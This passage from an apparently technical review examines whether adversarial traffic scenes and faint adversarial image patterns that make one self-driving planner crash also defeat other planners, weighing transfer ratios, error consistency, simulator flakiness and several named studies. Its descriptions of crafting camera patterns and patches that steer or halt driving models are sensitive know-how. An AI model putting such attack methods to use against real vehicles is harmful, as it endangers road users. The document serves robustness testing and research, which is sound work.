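| Source and target | Transfer ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| NMP to P3 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| P3 to PLT | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| IL to P3 | −0.07 | −0.23 to 0.09 |
| P3 to IL | 1.25 | below zero to above 2.5 |

It is safe to say that NMP, PLT and P3 each did worse on their own scenes than on any other system's. Wang and colleagues also conclude that P3's scenes carry over best. Those scenes ranked first among the borrowed scenes for all three other systems, but their lead over the runner-up was larger than the sampling error only for PLT. Testing more scenes would reduce the sampling error in all of these comparisons, but the study would still cover only four systems.

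The team also tried to repair P3 by retraining it on scenes built against it. P3's excess over its own baseline in those scenes fell from 23.5 points to 10.4. In scenes built against NMP, it fell from 5.5 points to 4.3, and in scenes built against PLT, from 4.6 to 3.5. The last two changes amount to about five scenes each and could easily be due to chance. The retraining seems mostly to have removed weaknesses that the search had found in P3 in particular.

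### Do two stacks fail in the same scenarios?

P3 crashed in 32.0 per cent of its own scenes, and PLT crashed in 22.2 per cent of them. As in the model of Eckhardt and Lee, one cannot tell from such rates how often both crashed in the same scene. To find out, a tester has to compare their results scene by scene.

A measure called error consistency does this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed it to compare image classifiers with people, using a statistic that social scientists had long used to compare two people's answers to a questionnaire. Let c_obs be the share of scenarios in which both stacks have the same result, whether both crash or both get through. Let c_exp be the share in which they would agree by chance. If the stacks get through shares p and q of the scenarios, then c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ, is

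κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A chance-corrected score of how often two self-driving stacks agree, by both passing or both failing a scenario, is one if they always agree, zero if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they tend to fail in different scenarios.

Suppose that two stacks each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and that both fail in 50 of them. Both then pass in 850, so they agree in 90 per cent of scenarios. Two unrelated stacks with these failure rates would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

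Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems have the same failure rate, κ equals the share of results that the second would have to copy from the first if it produced the rest independently. In the example, copying 44 per cent of the results gives about 44 shared failures, and the other six are shared by chance.

κ cannot reach one when the two failure rates differ. In the experiment by Knight and Leveson, program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on, but it failed about three times as often, so κ is only 0.51. κ is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which program's failures include the other's. It therefore makes sense to report κ together with the share of each stack's failures that the other reproduces.

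If a library of crash scenarios contains only those in which stack A failed, A's result is always the same, and κ is zero whatever B does. A tester who wants to use κ also has to keep the scenarios in which A did not fail.

The measure also needs a lot of data. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, the 95 per cent range for κ runs from about 0.35 to 0.54. Klein and colleagues found that the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider for systems that nearly always succeed, as a good driving stack does. They recommend estimating the range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and calculating κ for each.

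Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image networks of many designs, all trained on the same public collection of photographs. On all three kinds of altered image tested, the networks' errors agreed with each other more than people's errors did. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three. This fits the suspicion that shared training data can matter more than design, although the experiment did not vary the training data. They also warn that two systems must make the same errors if they work in the same way, but that making the same errors does not prove they do. For driving, a high κ supports the claim that two stacks fail in the same scenarios, but does not show that they fail for the same reason.

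### Running the source again

A stack that crashes once in a scenario often doesn't crash there again, though the arithmetic so far relies on it doing so. Software testers call a test flaky if the same program passes it on one run and fails it on another. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of the CARLA driving scenarios in one study were potentially flaky, because of bugs in the simulator and the way it renders images. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a lower rate in a different set-up, where between one and five per cent of tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure.

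*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that repeated runs of the same CARLA scenario left road users up to 59 centimetres from their average position, and a difference that small can turn a near miss into a collision.

Suppose stack A has no particular weakness but fails one run in ten at random. A tester runs 1,000 scenarios once and keeps the 100 that end in a crash. Rerunning A on those 100 will produce about ten crashes, and so will running a stack B with the same random failure rate. Without rerunning A, the tester would report that 90 per cent of A's failures are specific to A, even though A has no repeatable failures.

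Suppose A repeats 60 of its 100 recorded crashes when rerun, and B crashes in 30 of the same 100 scenarios. B reproduces 30 per cent of the recorded failures, but the fair comparison is with A's reruns, and B reproduces half as many failures as those do. For the same reason, the rate c(t→t) in the transfer ratio should come from fresh runs. A search keeps the runs that turned out worst, some of them by luck, so counting those same runs inflates the denominator and makes transfer look weaker than it is. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky simulations can considerably distort the results of randomised searches. With κ, the tester can compare two runs of A with each other to see how much agreement is possible even without a change of system.

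Running both stacks several times on each scenario and recording how often each stack crashes preserves evidence of intermittent failures. Keeping only the scenarios in which A crashes again on all three further runs removes nearly all chance crashes, since a scenario with a one-in-ten chance of a crash passes once in a thousand times. But it also removes seven out of eight scenarios in which A crashes half the time, and crashing that often is a serious weakness.

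### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

Crashes that no driver could avoid inflate κ, just as they inflate the overlap in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Adding 50 such crashes to the example with 1,000 scenarios raises κ from 0.44 to 0.61.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, identified avoidable crashes by rewinding the simulation. They ran a simple rule-based planner at a junction with two other cars, whose driving styles came from 50 trained policies. After each collision, the program went back two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of the same planner. If none of them avoided the collision, it gave control to a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. The program reran the other cars' policies instead of replaying their paths, so those cars could react to the new manoeuvre.

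In 15,000 runs with crossing traffic, the planner had 235 collisions. Different settings would have prevented 102, and a separate policy avoided another 53. The remaining 80, about a third, were counted as unavoidable. When the ego vehicle drove straight while an oncoming car turned across its path, only 15 of 153 collisions were counted as unavoidable. Some of the unavoidable crashes happened because another car left its course and drove at the ego vehicle. In one avoidable crash, the car in front stopped at a corner, and the planner braked, then accelerated again because its field of attention was too narrow.

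The verdict that a crash was avoidable is more reliable than the verdict that it was unavoidable. Finding an escape proves that the crash was avoidable, but failing to find one may only mean that the settings and the policy were not good enough.

A second approach is to calculate an escape path. *AdvSim* ensures that one exists, because it does not allow the altered vehicle to hit the human driver's recorded path. But a driver may still have had no reason to choose that path. The solver used by Seyam and colleagues has a related problem, because it receives the attacker's path in advance.

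In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit this foresight. The solver must keep the ego vehicle on its original course until 0.6 seconds after the threat becomes visible. A car braking ahead counts as visible once it has decelerated at more than two metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. The solver still knows what the attacker will do next, so the team added a check with a vehicle that only brakes in its lane. This vehicle avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that had passed the other tests, and never needed to brake harder than two metres per second squared.

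That vehicle is a basic reference driver, a fixed model of how a competent person would respond. In the cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle travels at 14 metres per second and a car travelling at 10 metres per second pulls in 12 metres ahead. During a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres, to 9.6. The driver then has to brake at 4² / (2 × 9.6), or about 0.8 metres per second squared, to lose the four metres per second of closing speed within that distance, which is gentle braking. If the tyres allow eight metres per second squared, the driver can avoid a collision at any gap above 3.4 metres, so a stack that crashes at 12 metres has failed where a competent driver would not.

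Some crashes are easier to avoid than others, and the braking required measures the difference. When Zeng and colleagues asked for harder scenarios in which the car ahead brakes, the median braking needed to avoid a crash rose from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second squared, while the number of valid scenarios from 100 cases fell from 73 to 64. Two stacks share a more serious weakness if they both fail when gentle braking would have been enough than if they both fail when the car would have had to brake almost as hard as its tyres allow.

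The check also has to start from the target's own position and speed. Suppose the other car pulls in four seconds after the start, as in the earlier example, and a third stack prefers 16 metres per second. By then the third stack is eight metres further along than A would be, so the gap is four metres and the closing speed is six metres per second. After the reaction time, only 0.4 metres are left, which is too short for any brakes to prevent a collision. A can easily avoid a collision in the same script, but the faster stack can do so only if it slows down before the other car pulls in.

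## Do traffic situations that defeat one planner defeat others?

When Wang and colleagues ran four driving systems on each other's worst scenes in 2021, about a fifth of the extra collisions carried over. Experiments on newer planners seem to contradict each other, mostly because the two teams built their scenes differently and measured different outcomes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenger* that hostile traffic that defeats one model often defeats others. Seyam and colleagues conclude that scenes for retraining a planner work best when they target that planner.

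### Hostile scenes built without a target planner

Xu and colleagues started with the 150 nuScenes validation recordings. In each one, a program chose a vehicle that had come near the recording car and gave it a new path. A generative network trained on ordinary driving proposed a batch of paths, and the program scored them, favoring those that stayed on the road, hit nothing and passed close to the recording car. For five rounds, it kept mostly the better paths, altered them slightly and scored them again. An image generator then turned the most threatening results into video for six cameras, producing 156 scenes.

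The team ran this search without a driving model, because rendering every candidate path and running a model on it would have taken too much computation. The other vehicle therefore threatens the path that the human driver took in the recording. The team also discarded any scene in which that path was no longer safe, so a planner could pass the whole test by ignoring the other vehicle and driving as the human did.

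Four end-to-end models then planned three seconds ahead from each moment of the videos, in open loop. The table gives the percentage of plans that led to a collision, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Model | Original recordings | Same recordings, redrawn by the image generator | Hostile scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
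| DiffusionDrive | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.67 |

Xu and colleagues report a rise of between 8.6 and 26.1 times the original rate. The redrawn recordings are a fairer baseline because they come from the same image generator as the hostile scenes. Against that baseline, the rise is between about 5.6 and 18 times. On either baseline, all four models did much worse in scenes that weren't aimed at any of them, which is good evidence of a common difficulty. The multiples don't show how unequal the increases were in percentage points. VAD's rate rose by almost seven points and SparseDrive's by less than one. DiffusionDrive has a larger multiple than UniAD only because its rate started lower, and its rise in points was less than half of UniAD's.

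The claim about transfer rests on a further test, in which the team took the scenes where one model had collided at least once and, for each of the other three models, counted how many of those scenes also led it to collide at least once. The team charted the rate for every pair of models and wrote that "a substantial portion" of the scenes defeated other models.

This way of counting makes failures easy to find, because each scene contains about 39 moments at which a model makes a plan, and one bad plan is enough. At the three-second horizon, 9.1 per cent of VAD's plans collided. If those collisions had fallen at random, 98 per cent of scenes would contain at least one, and VAD would appear to share nearly every failure of every other model. For SparseDrive, with 2.4 per cent of its plans colliding, the figure would be 62 per cent. Real collisions cluster in the worst scenes, so the true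 shares are lower. But a victim's failure rate on the filtered scenes is informative only when compared with its rate on all 156, which the test doesn't calculate. If the rate is higher on the filtered scenes, some scenes are harder than others for models in general, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Otherwise, the models share failures simply because they fail often.

The failures give some evidence of a shared weakness. Xu and colleagues manually reviewed UniAD and SparseDrive and found the same two kinds of mistake in both. Sometimes the model wrongly predicted where the other vehicle was going, and sometimes it predicted correctly but planned an unsafe path. In one scene, a car overtakes on the right, and UniAD does not yield because it predicts that the car will turn right. They suspect this comes from the training data, in which cars in the right-hand lane usually turn right. The two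 categories are broad, though, and most planning failures would fit one or the other.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, also worked from the recorded path but reversed the rule. Their program times another vehicle to reach a point on that path just as the ego vehicle does, so a planner that copies the human driver will crash. A second program calculates an escape by steering or braking. The 20 scenes tested were again hard for both models, with 9.6 per cent of UniAD's plans and 10.8 per cent of SparseDrive's hitting something at three seconds, against 1.0 and 0.2 per cent on the ordinary validation recordings. But similar collision rates can come from very different driving. At three seconds, UniAD's plans were on average 16.8 metres from the calculated escape, and SparseDrive's were 2.0 metres from it.

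### The same attacks in closed loop

In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the vehicles carry out their plans. The two planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, use the positions of other road users as input instead of camera images. The generator builds each attack against an ego vehicle that keeps going without reacting, and it doesn't use either planner's reactions. A planner fails if it causes a collision or its vehicle leaves the road. Each scenario runs four times.

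On 100 scenarios built from nuScenes traffic, Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose from zero to 6 per cent and Flow Planner's from 2 to 17 per cent. Zeng and colleagues then used the generator to make harder versions of two attacks. In the harder cut-in, the other car brakes to a stop after entering the ego vehicle's lane. The rates below compare the milder and harder versions of the same cases, so the baseline is already an attack, not ordinary traffic. CommonRoad is another public collection of traffic scenarios.

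| Attack | Cases | Flow Planner | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 62 | 9 to 58% | 2 to 15% |
| Car ahead brakes, nuScenes | 64 | 13 to 42% | 8 to 11% |
| Car ahead brakes, CommonRoad | 82 | 14 to 57% | 9 to 28% |

The harder attacks made both planners perform worse every time, but they affected Flow Planner much more, so a tester who knew only its results would badly overestimate the danger to Diffusion Planner. The published percentages also don't show whether the two planners fail in the same cases. If each of the 62 cut-ins counts as a single pass or fail, their error consistency κ could be as low as −0.31, if they never fail on the same cut-in, or as high as 0.23, if Flow Planner fails on every cut-in that Diffusion Planner does.

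In the CommonRoad scenarios, the generator started from Diffusion Planner's own plan, so each attack fitted that planner's intended path. Flow Planner still failed at least as often in the standard scenarios, at 18 per cent against Diffusion Planner's 13, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Fitting an attack to a planner's intended path is apparently not enough to make it specific to that planner. Seyam and colleagues' attacks also take account of how the planner reacts.

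A language model can also generate the threat. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with SCENGE, the method they present in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave the model a description of a harmless scene, traffic regulations, driving-test questions and a list of typical pre-crash situations. The model then proposed a dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Another program adjusted the recorded paths of four background vehicles so that they blocked the ego vehicle's view and its way out.

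Three agents that had learned to drive by trial and error collided in an average of 82.0 per cent of the resulting runs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios do not merely exploit one agent's flaws. The average partly supports this reading, because even if two agents had crashed every time, the third would have crashed in 46 per cent of runs. But without knowing how often the agents crash in ordinary traffic, we cannot rule out that all three were poor drivers.

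LMDrive, a driving model built on a large language model, did far better. Its driving score, which combines the distance completed with a deduction for offences, fell from 87.7 in ordinary traffic to 83.7 with the dangerous road user and 80.4 with the background vehicles as well. The last figure has a spread of 5.5 points, so part of the fall may be chance. The paper gives no collision rate for LMDrive, but its average infraction score fell only from 0.97 to 0.89, where one means no offences, so it probably did not crash in four runs out of five. The two tests differed somewhat because the team had to redesign the routes for LMDrive, which follows a series of spoken-style instructions.

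Liu and colleagues also staged two of the situations on a closed road with a real automated vehicle that had not been used in the search and whose make they keep confidential. It reacted too late to the pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. The team reports no runs with an easier version of either situation, so it is unclear how much the failures were due to the generated scenarios and how much to the vehicle handling pedestrians and left turns badly in general.

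### Scenes aimed at one planner

An aimed search uses the planner's own behaviour to decide what the other vehicle does. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. Let P(Y) be the probability that another vehicle takes path Y in ordinary traffic, and let J(π, Y) be the score that planner π earns for safe and efficient driving when it does. The ideal attacker picks path Y with a probability proportional to

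P(Y) × exp(−J(π, Y) / τ).

The number τ sets how strongly the attacker targets π. If τ is very large, the second factor is nearly the same for every path, so the result is ordinary traffic. As τ shrinks, the attacker concentrates on the paths that are worst for π.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two threatening manoeuvres, and that a tight cut-in is ten times as common as an odd sideways drift. Planner A scores two in the cut-in and zero in the drift, and crashes in both. Planner B crashes in the cut-in but handles the drift easily. With τ at 5, the cut-in makes up 87 per cent of the attacks on A, so B would crash in 87 per cent of them. With τ at 0.5, that share falls to 15 per cent. The stronger aim moves the search away from the weakness both planners share and towards one that only A has.

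Seyam and colleagues' search uses a copy of the planner's own planning head, so it is closely targeted at that planner. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the program sorts attacks into a grid by angle of approach and timing, and keeps the closest attack in each cell. The team then used a fixed geometric rule to sort the results into six types, and found that cut-ins dominate the attacks on DiffusionDrive but not those on SparseDrive.

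The team then retrained each planner on 50 of the scenes, with a calculated escape path as the correct answer for each scene. They mixed in ordinary nuScenes driving so that the hostile scenes made up about 14 per cent of the training examples. They retrained only the planning head. They tested the retrained planners in NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop test, which uses different scenes. The table gives the collision rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for each set of hostile scenes.

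| Hostile scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7 | 19.2 |
| Hand-scripted | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| *Challenger*-style | 19.1 | 38.8 |

Each planner gained most from its own scenes. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 points on its own scenes and by 6.7 points on SparseDrive's, so a little over a third of the benefit carried over. SparseDrive's rate fell by 15.8 points on its own scenes and by 12.3 points on DiffusionDrive's, so more than three quarters of the benefit carried over.

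The direction of the effect seems reliable. For each planner, all three training runs on its own scenes scored better than all three on the other planner's scenes. If it made no difference which planner the scenes were aimed at, that would happen by luck one time in 20 for a single planner and one time in 400 for both. But every run used the same 50 scenes, so repeating the runs doesn't show how another 50 would have done. Also, only two planners were tested, and the effect was large for one and small for the other, so we can't tell which size is typical.

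### Learning from a scene and crashing in it

These percentages measure how far the benefit of retraining carries over, not whether a scene that makes SparseDrive crash also makes DiffusionDrive crash. Before any retraining, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of the 50 scenes aimed at it, and DiffusionDrive crashed in 26 of its 50. Seyam and colleagues do not report how often either planner crashed in the other's scenes, which is needed to judge whether the two share failures.

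Retraining results don't show whether scenes that defeat one planner defeat others, because a planner may learn from a scene that it already survives. DiffusionDrive already survived nearly half of its own scenes, and these still supplied an example of a wide, safe escape. A planner may also crash in a scene and learn little from it. In CriticalScenes, Theocharous and colleagues retrained UniAD and SparseDrive on the same 100 hostile scenes. UniAD's open-loop collision rate on the 20 test scenes fell from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent, but its rate on NeuroNCAP only fell from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, as it hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones. SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent.

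The team hypothesises that SparseDrive's design made the difference. SparseDrive picks its path from a set of candidates, to which the team had added nine taken from the escape paths, whereas UniAD had to learn the new behaviour through its existing weights. The added candidates alone made SparseDrive slightly worse, at 57.0 per cent, so the retraining mattered too. The team also chose the version of SparseDrive that had done best in closed loop, which slightly inflates its result. The same model starts at 52.7 per cent here but at 28.0 per cent on the same benchmark in the work of Seyam and colleagues, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

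SparseDrive improves when trained on nearly any hostile scenes. Training on hand-scripted ones cut its failure rate from 28.0 to 17.9 per cent. Its large gain from DiffusionDrive's scenes may therefore reflect how readily it learns rather than a weakness the two planners share.

The hand-scripted scenes in the table used escape paths from a different program as the correct answers. When Seyam and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive the same scenes with escape paths they had calculated themselves, its collision rate fell to 30.8 per cent, the same rate as with the scenes aimed at SparseDrive. Scenes aimed at the wrong planner therefore helped DiffusionDrive no more than scenes aimed at no particular planner. Scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive itself lowered the rate by another 11.6 points, which is the best evidence in the paper that the aim matters.

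Zeng and colleagues found an even stronger effect from the manoeuvres the planner was taught as correct. Retraining Diffusion Planner on their attacks lowered its failure rate on critical scenarios from 36.8 to 34.0 per cent. Retraining it on nearly the same attacks, but with escapes that kept a following distance of 1.5 seconds, lowered the rate to 26.7 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from the escapes rather than the other car's behaviour. The planner also became more cautious in ordinary traffic and made slightly less progress.

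Seyam and colleagues argue that their figures understate the advantage of aiming, because the stand-in for DiffusionDrive misses nearly half of the real planner's collisions. This is true only if the missed collisions are as specific to DiffusionDrive as the ones the stand-in found. If other planners share most of the missed collisions, a better stand-in would find more scenes that help both planners, and the advantage would shrink.

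### A hostile driver that met new planners

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing collisions in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, CARS, trains a hostile driver against one planner, with a reward for closing in on the planner's vehicle and a bonus for hitting it. The team then stopped training the hostile driver and tested it against two other planners, one closely related to the original and another, CTG, with a different architecture.

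Xiao and colleagues checked whether a careful driver, as modelled in a United Nations regulation, would have avoided each collision. The modelled driver would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions with the original planner, 87.8 per cent with its relative and 86.0 per cent with CTG. The team infers that CARS does not depend on the planner used in training.

The hostile driver still caused many avoidable crashes with planners it had never met, but it seems to have been considerably less effective against them. The percentages are shares of the collisions that happened, so they would stay high even if collisions became rare. A hostile driver that caused only two crashes with a new planner, both avoidable, would score 100 per cent. The number of avoidable collisions fell from 362 with the original planner to 158 with its relative and 271 with CTG. If all three drove the same number of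 runs, those are drops of 56 and 25 per cent.

The close relative crashed less often than CTG, which has a different architecture. One would expect the opposite if shared design made failures carry over. CTG may crash more often in any traffic, and its crash rates without the hostile driver would show whether it does. Nobody can calculate a transfer ratio either, because there is no hostile driver trained against CTG for comparison.

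The method of attack carried over here. The hostile driver sees how the ego vehicle has been moving and adjusts its own path, so it adapts to each new planner during the run, which a library of fixed scenarios cannot do. Reusing the attacker may therefore be a good way to find crashes in a new stack, but testing whether two stacks fail in the same situation requires keeping the situation fixed.

### Does the aim explain the disagreement?

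Scenes made without a target planner may show what is hard for all planners, while scenes aimed at one planner may show weaknesses specific to it. This would explain the results above, and Xu and colleagues and Seyam and colleagues could both be right. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, with some qualifications.

All the planners tested on scenes not aimed at a particular planner did worse in them, including the four models in *Challenger* and LMDrive. But the size of the drop varied so much that calling these scenes hard for every planner is too simple. Scenes built around a recorded path do, in a sense, target the human driver who drove it. A planner that has learned to copy human drivers stays near that path and meets the threat, while one that strays from it may miss the threat, as P3 may have missed the threats aimed at IL. The weakness these scenes reveal may be one shared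 by planners that imitate the same drivers.

The main evidence for the other half of the explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, whose scenes did the most damage to the planners they targeted, and from DiffusionDrive's retraining results. SparseDrive's results fit less well, because the scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive helped SparseDrive more than either untargeted set did. The better escape paths could account for the small difference of 2.2 points from the hand-scripted set, but that hardly supports the explanation.

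The severity of the attack also matters. When Zeng and colleagues made their attacks harder without aiming them at either planner, both planners failed more often. So an aimed search that reaches very dangerous scenes can also find situations that defeat many planners, like the cut-in at eight metres in the earlier example. Comparing aimed and unaimed sets of scenes is fair only if both require about the same braking from a competent driver.

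None of these experiments changed only the aim. *Challenger* tested in open loop and counted collisions, while Seyam and colleagues tested in closed loop and measured the effect of retraining. Seyam and colleagues already have most of what a direct comparison needs, because their aimed, hand-scripted and *Challenger*-style scenes all come from the same image generator. They would only have to run the two original planners on all the scenes and count the crashes scene by scene. With 50 scenes in each set, each crash rate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the comparison could detect a large difference but not a small one.

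Even a clear result would apply to a narrow group of planners. UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive all learned to drive from nuScenes, which holds 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, less than six hours of driving in total. *Challenger*, CriticalScenes, and Seyam and colleagues tested only planners from this group, and all three tested SparseDrive. The four are among the 13 planners in the experiments described here, not counting the confidential test vehicle. The three planners tested against the CARS driver also faced it in nuScenes traffic. Diffusion Planner learned from nuPlan, a larger collection, and Liu and colleagues tested their agents and LMDrive in the CARLA simulator.

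If UniAD's mistake about the overtaking car does come from its training data, other planners trained on nuScenes may share it, but a planner trained on data from roads where drivers often overtake on the right might not.

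## Do images that mislead one driving model mislead others, including cars on sale?

A planner can fail even in harmless traffic if somebody alters its camera images, for instance with a printed patch on the road, a doctored sign or a faint pattern laid over the video. Images that mislead one model seem to transfer to models of different design even less than the dangerous traffic in the previous section does.

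A component failure occurs when one part of the stack gives a wrong output, such as when an image network misses a stop sign. It becomes a system failure if the vehicle then does something wrong, such as driving past the sign. Many component failures never become system failures, so a test on an image network may reveal little about a car that contains it.

### One pattern, four planners

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners with an attack method called DERAIL, which adds a pattern to the camera image that is too faint for a person to notice but steers the planner towards a dangerous path. The planners were DiffusionDrive and three variants of a single design, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense. All four rate a fixed set of candidate paths and return the one with the highest rating, and no later step checks whether that path is safe. DiffusionDrive has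 20 candidates and GTRS-Dense has 16,384.

The team first made a separate pattern for each combination of planner and image. DiffusionDrive's rate of at-fault collisions rose from 1 to 38 per cent, and the GTRS planners' rates rose from between 8 and 11 per cent to between 26 and 51 per cent. The benchmark simulates each planned path without giving the planner new images, so these results are closer to open loop than to closed loop. They do show that all four planners share a failure mode, in which a suitable pattern can make the planner choose a dangerous path.

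To test whether the patterns transferred, the team made one fixed pattern for each planner and added it to every image that the other three received. Between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, the patterns had almost no effect in either direction. Within the GTRS family, part of the effect carried over, and the team published figures only for these pairs. The table shows some of these figures, which are average driving scores from zero to one. A scene scores zero if the planner's car causes a collision or leaves the road.

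| Planner | Unaltered images | Its own pattern | GTRS-DP's pattern | GTRS-Dense's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | 0.87 | 0.09 | (own) | 0.81 |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | (own) |

GTRS-DP's pattern lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.862 to 0.776, and GTRS-Dense's pattern lowered GTRS-DP's from 0.875 to 0.808. These falls are similar (0.086 and 0.067), but the transfer ratios, calculated on scores instead of collisions, are 0.30 and 0.09. The ratios differ mainly because GTRS-DP's score collapses under its own pattern, which makes the second ratio's denominator large. GTRS-Aug lost only about a tenth as much to related models' patterns as to its own, which Bouzidi and colleagues attribute to training that had hardened it against altered images.

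The patterns carried over much better from one scene to another than from one planner to another. On GTRS-DP, a single fixed pattern lowered the score by 76 per cent, slightly more than patterns made separately for each image. On the other three planners, a fixed pattern lowered it by 28 to 51 per cent, compared with 47 to 65 per cent for separate ones. So one pattern can work against the same planner on many streets, whereas a badly timed cut-in can endanger several planners but exists only in one traffic situation.

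### Why the patterns stayed within the family

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the result to what the planners have in common. The three GTRS planners use the same image network, VoVNet-99. They also prepare the camera images in the same way, cropping three pictures, joining them side by side and scaling the result to 2,048 by 512 pixels. DiffusionDrive uses a different network, ResNet-34, and scales the pictures to 1,024 by 256, so one of its pixels covers the same area as four of theirs. Averaging four pixels can erase a fine pattern, such as one that brightens two of them and darkens the other two by the same amount.

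This is plausible, but DiffusionDrive differs from the GTRS planners in its network, its resolution and how it produces paths, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes. DiffusionDrive was also the only planner from outside the GTRS family, so the finding of "near zero between families" depends on that one planner.

Two other results from the same paper offer a little more evidence about the cause. Some of the effect carried over between GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, although they produce their paths in different ways. That suggests the image network and the preparation of the images matter more than the planning head. The team also tried to remove the patterns by smoothing the images, which blurs fine detail much as scaling down does. Smoothing cut DiffusionDrive's loss from 58 to 33 per cent of its score, but GTRS-DP's only from 74 to 73 per cent. If GTRS-DP's patterns consisted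 of detail too fine for DiffusionDrive's lower resolution, smoothing should have weakened them. The image network therefore looks like the more important cause, unless the smoothing was much milder than halving the resolution.

But an image pattern that misleads one model may not mislead another, even if their image networks are similar. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) tested two closely related models, CILRS and CILR. Both use a ResNet and turn a camera image into steering and acceleration commands. In seven simulated videos, patterns made for CILRS shifted its steering by an average of 29 degrees, and patterns made for CILR shifted its steering by an average of 26 degrees. The patterns made for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, as did those from two rival methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how closely such patterns fit one model's internal structure. They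 tested transfer only from CILRS to CILR, and in open loop.

Demontis and colleagues found the same problem with classifiers of the same type trained on different data. So when carmakers buy from a common supplier, it probably matters whether their cars run the same trained network or only networks of the same type.

### A success rate of 100 per cent

Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as a success if the score falls at all, so in the transfer test they report a success rate of 100 per cent for patterns that lowered GTRS-Aug's score by only about 0.03. They appear to apply this rule to the average over a whole recorded drive, because in a test on a single drive every success rate is either zero or 100 per cent. In that test, a patch of random colours had a success rate of 100 per cent against GTRS-Aug, although the planner's score fell by only 0.01 per cent and its collision rate did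 not change.

The success rate is a poor measure of how serious a patch's effect is, because any drop in score counts as a success, however small. A change with no real effect will lower the score about half the time by chance. In a larger test, on about half of the benchmark's drives, random patches succeeded in 42 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the planner, and patches designed for each planner succeeded in 51 to 69 per cent. For GTRS-Aug, the designed patch succeeded in 51 per cent of cases and the random one in 48 per cent. Yet the designed patch raised the collision rate from 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, while the random patch left it at 2.6.

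Collision rates are easier to interpret, but the transfer test was small. All its collision rates are multiples of 1/79, so the team probably used 79 scenes. If so, GTRS-DP's pattern raised the number of scenes in which GTRS-Dense crashed from five to eight. GTRS-Dense's pattern raised GTRS-DP's number from four to nine, and each of the two patterns raised GTRS-Aug's from nine to 12. If the patterns were as likely to prevent a collision as to cause one, five changes would all be for the worse one time in 32, and three would be one time in eight. The paper calls the transfer within the family "statistically meaningful", which is a stronger claim than these counts support. Running a random pattern on the same scenes would have given a proper baseline.

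### When the rest of the stack overrules the network

The DERAIL collision rates apply to planners whose chosen path goes unchecked, but complete stacks often include a component that can reject a bad path. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete camera-based research stacks, TCP, NEAT and Rails. All three come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. The team designed each patch with full knowledge of the stack's neural network but left the rest of the software unchanged.

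Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three stacks. Each car halted on an open road and did not finish its route. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, so the car was not simply reacting to an unfamiliar object.

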